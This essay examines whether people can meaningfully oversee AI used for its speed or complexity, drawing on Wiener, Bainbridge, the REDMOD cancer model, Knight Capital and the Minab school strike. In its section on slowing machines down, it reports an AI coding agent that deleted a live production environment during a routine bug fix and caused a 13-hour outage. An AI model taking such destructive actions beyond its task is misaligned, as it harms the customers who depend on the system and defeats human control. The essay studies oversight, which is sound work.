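# Whether people can oversee AI that is used for its speed or complexity

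## The argument and its origins

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, airlines and armed forces all rely on some form of it, and the European Union wrote a requirement for it into Article 14 of its AI Act of 2024. Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has enough knowledge, time and power to change a bad outcome. But people often choose AI because it acts faster than they can or finds patterns they cannot recognise, and either advantage seems to leave the overseer unable to judge what the system has done.

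A clear recent example is REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection Model), which researchers at the Mayo Clinic built to find pancreatic cancer on CT scans before a tumour is visible. It outlines the pancreas, measures hundreds of features of the tissue's texture and calculates a risk score. The study, published in *Gut* in April 2026, used scans from 219 patients whom radiologists had cleared but who were later diagnosed with the disease, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. In the test, REDMOD detected 73% of these early cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists who read the same scans detected 39%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, explained the gap to GI & Hepatology News for *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, saying that the scan contains the information,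 but "below the threshold of human visual perception".

Suppose a radiologist receives such a flag for a scan that looks normal. A second look is unlikely to show whether the flag is right, because experts find no mass in these cancers even when they re-examine the images. Overruling every flag that the radiologist can't confirm by eye would discard the detections the hospital installed the system to make, but accepting every flag would send many healthy people for further tests, since REDMOD wrongly flags about 19% of patients without cancer. At those rates, in a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 high-risk patients, ten of whom have a hidden cancer, it would flag seven of the ten and about 187 of the healthy patients.

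The example is not clear-cut, because the radiologists could see some signs of cancer in the scans. They caught more than a third of the cancers and were better than the model at clearing healthy patients, with 92.2% correct against 81.1% in Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*. An ultrasound with a tissue sample, or months of monitoring, can also eventually show whether the model or the radiologist was right. But Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that nobody has yet defined the steps for resolving a flag, as mammography programmes have for borderline findings, and so far the researchers have tested the model only on old scans. For now, a radiologist would naturally check a flag by looking at the scan, but the model was meant to be better than radiologists at that.

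### The argument in three premises

Speed creates the same difficulty. A driver who has to take over a partly automated car in an unexpected situation may not have enough time to react, as Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues note in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*.

1. People use the system because it acts faster than they can, or because it finds patterns they cannot recognise.
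2. Meaningful oversight needs someone who can tell in time whether a decision is acceptable, and who can change it.
3. Someone who could not do the task at that speed, or could not see that pattern, cannot meet this requirement.

If all three hold, nobody can meaningfully oversee the system, and oversight fails where the case for using AI is strongest.

Premise 1 sets the argument's scope. It excludes a company that uses AI to sort invoices because software costs less than clerks, since any clerk could check the sorting.

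Under premise 2, people must be able to make a judgement and act on it, both in time. Speed and complexity prevent this in different ways. A fast system may be easy to understand, and an engineer who reads the logs an hour later may see at once what went wrong, but by then it is too late to act. The radiologist could study the scan for a week and still have no basis for accepting or rejecting the flag. This problem is called opacity, which means that people cannot follow how the system gets from input to output. Slowing the system down would give the engineer a chance to intervene, but it would not help the radiologist.

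The argument depends most on premise 3, which is the least obvious of the three. Under this premise, people who cannot do a task also cannot judge the result. But many people who could never compose a symphony can hear a wrong note. A system may also beat people on average and still make particular mistakes that a person would catch. This is at least plausible for REDMOD, since the radiologists had a better record with healthy patients.

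### Where the argument comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set out much of the worry in 1960, before most of the technology existed. His paper in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, answered people who thought that machines produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore always interfere with them. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such programs could beat the person who had written them, with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

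Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build. But they might understand it only long after it had finished its task, in which case human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He argued that human slowness alone could nullify control, just as a car may run into a wall before the driver can react to what his senses tell him and stop.

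Wiener also separated the power to intervene from the knowledge of when to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because the limbs send no signal about their position. A person with a working off switch is in much the same state if the machine handles data too fast for a human to follow, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The harm can also be slow. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In either case, the overseer has to learn of the problem before the damage is beyond repair. The overseer's time budget is the interval between the first sign of a bad decision and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented, and it can be milliseconds or half a year.

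Wiener supported his argument with analogies and the example of a checkers program, but no measurements. He also treated complexity as a kind of slowness, because people would eventually understand the machine, but late. He therefore recommended that human understanding keep pace with the machine's performance, and that where people cannot interfere, they make sure of the purpose they put into it.

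In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the problem in process industries and on flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to watch for faults. One obstacle was attention, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

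Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious: managers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person can, taking account of more factors and using more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a higher level whether the results are "acceptable". But if managers use the computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the operator has no standard for deciding which results to accept.

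This made complexity a separate problem, which it had not been in Wiener, because more time would not supply the missing standard. The half-hour limit rests on experiments, while the impossible task rests on reasoning that assumes the operator can check the computer only with the judgement it replaced. Operators often have other evidence, such as a spoiled batch or a second gauge. Bainbridge herself saw one way to preserve a detailed human check, which was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even where this is not the most efficient technique. This would give up part of the advantage named in premise 1. Her computers also ran on rules that somebody had written down, whereas REDMOD learned from examples, so a radiologist has no written rules to check it against.

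The wording that most closely matches the three premises comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Writers in that debate use "meaningful human control" to mean human involvement that keeps people in charge of, and answerable for, what a system does. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Davidovic attributed the argument to sceptics of such control. They hold that the speed or complexity that justifies using AI also rules out meaningful oversight, since AI is "doing things precisely because humans cannot". Defenders of human control, Davidovic wrote, would answer that people can exercise judgement earlier, while they develop and test the system or when they put it to use in a particular place, for a particular task and within set limits.

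Davidovic found this answer reasonable but warned that control will sometimes be impossible, or an illusion that distracts from better safeguards. Her later paper *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* separates five purposes that human control might serve, and her *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) calls for a taxonomy of the ways people can exert it.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, have since extended the argument from machines that act by themselves to systems that only advise military commanders. They argue that time pressure, the limits of human thinking and the systems' opacity can together leave people with only a marginal role in decisions that are still formally theirs. If they are right, requiring a person to approve every decision does not answer premise 3.

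### Oversight, control and the loop

Writers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. In their usage, control is operational, meaning that people prevent failures by setting limits before a system runs or intervening while it runs. Oversight either happens after the fact or is part of management and governance, and it serves to detect failures, correct them and give people incentives to avoid more. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anybody to supervise, so engineers control it by building in limits beforehand. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it.

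The distinction between oversight and control is not sharp. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming, in which experts attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, as oversight, but they add that using the results to prevent anything requires control. Premise 2 requires both, because an overseer has to detect a bad decision and be able to change it. The argument, like much of the literature, therefore uses "oversight" broadly, to include what Manheim and Homewood call control.

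Another set of terms describes a person's role in a system's decisions. With a person *in* the loop, the system waits for approval before acting. Davidovic uses the example of CODE, a US project in which one operator supervises a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator marks out the search area, confirms what the drones have classified as a target and authorises the attack. With a person *on* the loop, the system goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Aegis, a naval weapon system that can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, can work this way, although its commander chooses among four levels of autonomy and may require approval for some kinds of threat. With a person *out of* the loop, the system selects and acts without anyone reviewing the individual decision. HARPY, an Israeli weapon, circles over an area that its operators choose before launch and destroys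 the radars it detects there.

These labels describe a person's position relative to the system, which does not by itself show how much oversight that person has. Manheim and Homewood point to people whose only job is to approve what a computer has already decided, in a process not designed to use their judgement. Such a person is in the loop but oversees nothing. HARPY has nobody in the loop, but somebody decided where it would search and what it would look for.

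### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a better test than position. They start from the aim of reducing risk, treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- **Knowledge**, which they call epistemic access. The overseer understands enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The knowledge can have gaps, so long as it suffices for the job.
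- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only the appearance of this, and so does an organisation that ignores objections by default.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can settle on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, as does a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, such as watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles.
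- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system might meet the other conditions and use them to do harm.

Speed threatens knowledge when a warning leaves only seconds to react. In extreme cases it also threatens causal power, because the chance to override the system (to cancel or replace its decision) passes before anyone can act. A person with very little time can sometimes still make a real decision. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures somebody. That worker could see what was about to happen, and the emergency called for one obvious response. Complexity alone threatens only knowledge. The radiologist with the REDMOD flag may be alert, well-meaning and entirely free to disregard it, but still not know enough to judge it.

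Overseers' self-control and intentions can also fail, and a good system makes some of these failures more likely. People who work with a reliable machine sensibly turn their attention to other things, and after a long run without trouble they may grow careless. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement, is most likely with the best-performing systems. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that troubled Bainbridge, that the people whose imperfections a system is meant to overcome end up overseeing it. They call this typical of some areas of AI-based medical diagnosis.

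Sterz and colleagues hold that knowledge, causal power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If the argument is right and nobody meets these conditions, a safeguard is lost, and the system may also cause a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly answer. But Sterz and colleagues also treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Premise 2 reads as all or nothing, while in practice an overseer may catch some kinds of error in time and miss others.

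### The stages of a system's life

People can exercise judgement at several points besides the individual decision. During development, they choose a system's purpose, the data it learns from and the limits on what it may do. In testing, they measure how it performs. In fielding, they decide to use the tested system in a particular setting. The system then produces its individual decisions during operation, and afterwards people can review the record and retrain, restrict or withdraw it.

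Developing REDMOD included choosing scans and tissue features. Its testers used old scans from patients whose later diagnoses were on record, so they could count the model's mistakes without seeing the signs it detected. A radiologist reading a new scan has no later diagnosis to check against. Fielding the model would involve deciding which patients to scan, what score should raise a flag and what should happen next. Goenka has suggested starting with people who have newly developed diabetes and other signs of raised risk. In operation, a radiologist would face one flag at a time, and reviewers could later compare the flags with the patients' outcomes.

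Real-time oversight is oversight of individual decisions while somebody can still stop or change them. Earlier oversight is human judgement before the system acts, during development, testing or fielding. Several people can share either kind. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a real-time layer from a systemic one. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, developers follow results over many cases and may retrain the model. A third layer, compliance, enforces regulations and contracts.

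Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a hospital might oversee REDMOD fairly well even if nobody on its staff could tell whether a given flag was right, but it could not do so by the measure in premise 2. Much of the disagreement about oversight arises because some writers use the first measure and others use the second.

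### Three possible replies

Those who deny premise 3 hold that people can judge decisions they could not have made themselves. Sometimes people have evidence that the system lacked, such as the result of a later biopsy. Sometimes a decision made in a millisecond does no harm until a week later, which leaves time to review it. Some results are also far easier to check than to produce, such as the answer to a crossword clue. This difference in difficulty, the checking gap, ranges from wide to almost nonexistent depending on the task, so the objection to premise 3 may hold for only some systems.

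Another option is to widen premise 2 so that earlier oversight counts. Davidovic attributes this reply to the defenders of human control. It requires sound human judgement about the system and the conditions of its use, rather than about each decision. Testers can spend months on a machine that acts in milliseconds, and they can use cases with known answers. But they also have to anticipate what the machine will encounter in use, and it is far from obvious that a person who approves a system has approved everything it later does.

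The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and either use the system without meaningful oversight or not use it. Manheim and Homewood think some uses, arguably including a text-adventure game, need little supervision. Where more is at stake, they want developers to show that their arrangements are sufficient for the risk, because meaningful supervision is not always possible. Bainbridge had already reached a stricter conclusion about plants such as nuclear reactors, where some failures run their course within a few seconds. She wrote that such failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

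## Speed: when people have no time to intervene

A system can be fast in three ways that matter for oversight. It may make each decision very quickly, as a trading program does when it places an order within a millisecond. It may make a great many decisions a day, even if none of them is especially quick, like software that processes an insurer's claims. Or an opponent or competitor may set the pace, so that any pause puts the system's users at a disadvantage. The insurer can handle volume by hiring more reviewers, but more reviewers would not give anyone time to check an order placed within a millisecond. An army may have hours to consider each target and still rush because it expects the enemy to move first.

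### The time budget

To oversee a decision in real time, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to respond, decide what to do and do it. All this has to fit into the time budget, before the harm is beyond prevention:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget*

The time to act includes the time an intervention needs to take effect, such as the seconds a car takes to stop after the driver brakes.

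This condition does not depend on how fast the machine computes. A bank's software may freeze a customer's card milliseconds after an odd purchase. If the freeze is a mistake, the customer has an awkward moment at the till, rings the bank and gets the card back. An employee has hours to correct the decision because so little of the harm is permanent. The bottle factory that Wiener imagined is the opposite case. Anyone could understand the problem by looking into the warehouse, and stopping production is easy, but noticing the unsold bottles took all the available time.

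Any of the other steps can do the same. Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The boy sees the flood at once, but if he had to look for the right charm in his master's library, he might drown before he found it. Understanding can be slow even for experts. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. The controller can also leave people less time to intervene, because it compensates for a growing fault and so hides it until the fault is beyond the controller's control.

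Training can recover some of this time. Bainbridge thought that operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised on a simulator until they no longer had to work them out. But this requires someone to have foreseen every category of failure.

People can have only seconds to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying straight at the ship at 1,000 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 25 seconds. If ten missiles appear at once and one officer has to judge them in turn, the officer has 2.5 seconds for each. The actual time is shorter because the ship's interceptor needs time to fly. If it has to meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship and takes five seconds to get there, the officer has 15 seconds in total, or 1.5 seconds for each of the ten.

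The officer could treat all ten as a single attack and make one decision to defend the ship, which would again allow 15 seconds to decide. The danger is that one of the ten may not be part of the attack. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

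A high volume of decisions can make oversight difficult even when no reviewer has to hurry. If a system makes ten thousand decisions a day and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight hours each. Whether the review is worth 63 salaries depends on how serious the mistakes are, and an organisation that calls it impossible may only mean that it is expensive. Checking a computer's work can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a system performed worse when the operator had a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

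### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, an automated system that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, cost it more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The router was conventional software without AI, but the case isolates the problem that speed creates for overseers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what people knew and when in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued in a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

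The fault was years old. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was full, and did not test the function again. In late July 2012 a technician installed the code meant to replace Power Peg on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

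At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

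The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, 212 small customer orders had resulted in more than four million trades.

That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review one by one. But the overseers only needed to see that the router as a whole had gone wrong, and they had 89 minutes of unread warnings before the market opened and an obvious sign as soon as it did. They could have safely disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards could have saved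 most of the money.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, and it faulted Knight for having no automatic limit to stop the orders. Speed ruled out one kind of oversight at Knight and made delay in another very expensive, but people working at an ordinary pace could still have prevented the disaster.

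### More than 1,000 targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large-scale attack on Iran. According to O'Connor, they used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Maven, built by the company Palantir, brings intelligence together and lets officers plan strikes in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described it as condensing hours or days of work into minutes.

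A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams can work at the same time and analysts may have studied a building long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small", but he was speaking as an informed outsider and gave no measurement.

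Accounts of what the AI contributed also differ. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cited earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

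One strike that day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Some US analysts noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

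A senior officer had to approve each target before it could join the strike list, and the database carried automatic warnings about obsolete intelligence, according to the Turkish outlet Harici, which relayed CNN's reporting. Cohen wrote in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report, that senior commanders bypassed such warnings before approving strikes, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

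Officials disagree about how much AI was to blame for the strike. Those who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause and a common human error was probably responsible. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Semafor added that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. But officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that it had found several causes, including compressed timelines, heavy reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and misclassification of the site. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The claim in that title is the belief of retired general David Petraeus, not a finding.

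The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so the public does not know how long the approving officer looked at this target, what Maven displayed, or whether anyone asked for images to be compared. In July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter asking why the military had ignored an analyst's concerns, and why the school had stayed on the target list for years after a warning to remove it.

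If CNN's sources are right, Minab is poor evidence that machine speed made oversight impossible. Signs of the error had been visible for about ten years, and commanders with the power to act had a warning that their intelligence was old. Comparing satellite images could have revealed the school. The commanders ran short of time because they wanted to keep up a pace they had largely chosen. AI may still have made things worse by making that pace possible. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions have often led to civilian deaths, and that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

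Nobody could reverse the missile strike at Minab, but people had days or weeks to correct the campaign as a whole. About 12,000 more strikes followed within the month, and lessons from Minab might have protected people near those targets. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Yet Cohen's sources said that Central Command, which ran the campaign, restricted what investigators had learned to a handful of officers, and that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. Another US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

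### Slowing the machine down

If people cannot keep up with a machine, they can try to slow it down. Bainbridge argued that if an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them at a rate, and by methods and criteria, that the operator can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot go back through its steps to see how far they agree. A slower rate was enough for Knight, whose engineers could read their own code, but it would not be enough for a system whose method nobody can follow.

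Users seldom have to slow down everything a system does. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. A coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, was assigned a routine bug fix. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live system that customers depend on, and caused a 13-hour outage. The agent could have worked at full speed on everything else and waited for permission only before the deletion. Deleting a live system should be rare, so waiting even an hour for permission each time would slow the agent's work very little.

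An approval step slows an AI system down, but it adds safety only if people use the delay to check the agents' work. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in security, AI safety and related fields, and found that as agents prove useful, people read their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

A pause stops the system while people find out what is wrong. This would have suited Knight, which could have disconnected the router and lost only some business while it looked for the fault. But an aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so, as Bainbridge pointed out, somebody has to stabilise it.

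When there are many similar decisions, a reviewer can judge them in batches. An official might check the rule behind 500 benefit letters and then read a few of them. This works when the cases are likely to share the same faults, as the letters would if the rule were wrong, but it works badly when only one case has a fault, such as one out-of-date entry in a long list of military sites.

Reviewing a sample takes even less time. One reviewer could check one in a hundred of the ten thousand daily decisions in five hours. If 1% of all decisions are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance falls to about 10%, and it takes ten days of sampling to get back to 63%. Reviewers can therefore learn from samples that a system has started to go wrong, and roughly how often, but on average 99 of every 100 bad decisions still go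 through without review. A shop can accept this for refunds that it wrongly refused, since it can pay them later, but a patient whom a hospital wrongly sent home may suffer harm that can't be undone.

It is often better to choose which decisions to review by what is at stake. If 200 of the ten thousand would be hard to reverse, reviewing all of them takes ten hours, which two people can manage. Someone still has to identify those 200, and at this volume that usually means relying on automatic alarms.

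How much a delay for human review matters depends on why people wanted the speed. Often speed is a by-product of automation. Hospitals would use REDMOD, the cancer-detection model, for the patterns it finds, and a radiologist could take a day to review a flag without losing that benefit. An applicant who used to wait three weeks for a loan decision will hardly mind an extra hour. For the ship under attack, however, a 30-second delay is the same as having no defence, so people have to exercise all their judgement earlier, when they set the limits within which the system may fire.

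### Opponents who will not slow down

In a competition, even a short delay can put one side behind. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An opponent who leaves people out could be orders of magnitude faster, which makes human review "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

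The article's best evidence comes from the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. An hour spent reviewing a repair uses about 4% of the time available if attackers need a day, but no human review fits into a minute. So the argument does not yet rule out every human review of a repair, but it would if the projection proved right.

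The article does not conclude that people should leave every decision to machines. It distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones, and treats automatic repairs to an isolated computer system very differently from automatic lethal strikes. Where reviewers cannot really check the system, it argues that users should either slow the system down or narrow its task until reviewers can, or admit that it is autonomous and design the controls accordingly. Keeping a reviewer who merely signs would add the delay of human control without removing the risks of autonomy.

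The argument also depends on the faster side gaining something from its speed, which was doubtful for many of the targets in Iran. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders to decide "faster than the enemy can react". But buildings do not move, and the attackers chose the day the war began, so they could have checked their list against recent images first. The need for surprise did give them a reason to hurry over people and mobile weapons. The strikes of the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who might have gone into hiding if the attack had started slowly.

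The pace did not win the war either. O'Connor repeats an Axios report, which cited sources, that by July Cooper had told the White House that the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets. Iran was still fighting in late November. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. The war suggests that anyone who rejects human review because of the enemy's pace should have to explain what the time saved will achieve, although one war cannot show that speed is useless.

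Among companies, a regulator can remove much of the disadvantage by slowing everyone equally. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set limits. If the regulator enforces the rule, a careful firm need not fear losing business to rivals that skip the checks. Knight was breaking the rule when its router failed. States at war have no such regulator. They would have to agree on limits beforehand and verify each other's compliance, which is difficult when a supervised weapon may differ from an autonomous one only by a software setting.

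## Complexity: judging results people could not have produced

Extra time does not help a radiologist judge a REDMOD flag, because the difficulty is complexity. Complexity can involve several obstacles, and not all of them stop a person from judging the result.

One difficulty is the number of factors involved. A loan officer can weigh a handful of facts about an applicant, but not ten thousand. Deep-learning systems learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal settings. Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that people have no real prospect of overseeing some of these systems, because nobody can track that many factors and weigh them against one another.

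People can also miss a pattern when all the data is in front of them. Radiologists have the whole scan on the screen, but they don't see the texture that REDMOD measures.

Engineers can print out every number in a neural network and still be unable to explain why it gave one output rather than another. Ferreira says that people authored the training process but not the algorithm it produced. This makes mistakes hard to predict, but they can still be easy to recognise. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes how Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Any passenger who looked up could have corrected the mistake.

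Finally, simple systems can produce results nobody expected when they interact. Suppose two booksellers each use a program that sets the price of a rare book 10% above the other's. Each rule fits on one line, but the price rises by 21% every time both programs have had a turn. Each seller already understands their own program, but somebody has to see both programs to oversee the result.

### Robbins's dilemma

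The most popular remedy for opaque AI systems is to require them to explain their decisions. Robbins (2019) argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that this requirement defeats its own purpose, which is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives its reasons. The loan officer will overturn the decision if the reasons are that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, but may let it stand if the reason is that the applicant has too much debt for their income. To judge this, the officer must already know which considerations are acceptable. But in that case, Robbins says, the bank could have written those considerations into an ordinary program, with the reasons visible in its code, and had no need for machine learning. If the officer does not know which considerations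 are acceptable, the explanation does not help, because the officer has nothing to compare it with. Robbins's example is an algorithm that paints modern art and gives a reason for each brush stroke. There is no agreed list of good reasons for a brush stroke, so nobody could use the explanation to reject one.

Robbins concluded that machine learning should not make decisions that require an explanation. Many decisions don't require one. For instance, the reason a bank's software froze a card hardly matters, since the customer can confirm the purchase.

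The first half of the dilemma is too strong. Buijsman replies in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023) that people can often make judgments that they could not write down as rules. They can tell a cat from a dog, and a good driver from a bad one, without being able to define either. In a similar case from Robbins's own paper, doctors have rules of thumb about the size, colour and shape of dangerous moles but find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like. People can also know which factors matter without knowing how much each one does. A lender may be sure that income, debt and payment history all count but still need data to find the right weight for each.

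But people are already good at recognising cats and driving. Premise 1 concerns systems that people use because they find patterns nobody recognises, and for those the second half of the dilemma is the problem. Robbins considers a diagnostic algorithm that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not say whether that was a sensible reason or a fluke, but researchers could find out by testing whether patients with that eye colour really have the disease more often. If they do, the eye colour is a new sign of the disease, and doctors or an ordinary program can use it from then on.

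Robbins takes this as support, because the machine-learning system no longer has to make the decision. It is also a concession, because people are now judging a pattern they could not have found. In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) calls an explanation used this way a "hypothesis generator".

The reply has two limits. Testing takes time, so it does nothing for the first patient whose diagnosis depends on eye colour. The reply also works only if people can state the pattern, and a weighted mixture of several hundred texture measurements has no name like "eye colour". Researchers can still test whether the mixture predicts cancer, as the REDMOD team did, but the test doesn't show them what the pattern is.

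### Hard to find, easy to check

According to premise 3, people cannot judge a result they could not have produced. The clearest evidence against this comes from mathematics, where checking a result can be far easier than producing it.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formula that the company's AI model Claude Fable had helped to find. It disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a notorious problem in algebra, for three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move every point of a space to another point by formulas made of additions and multiplications. Each such map has a Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much it stretches the space around a given point. If that measure is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture said, another polynomial map can always undo the first. That would be impossible if two points landed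 in the same place. The new map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone with school algebra can confirm that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is zero. The remaining step is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new.

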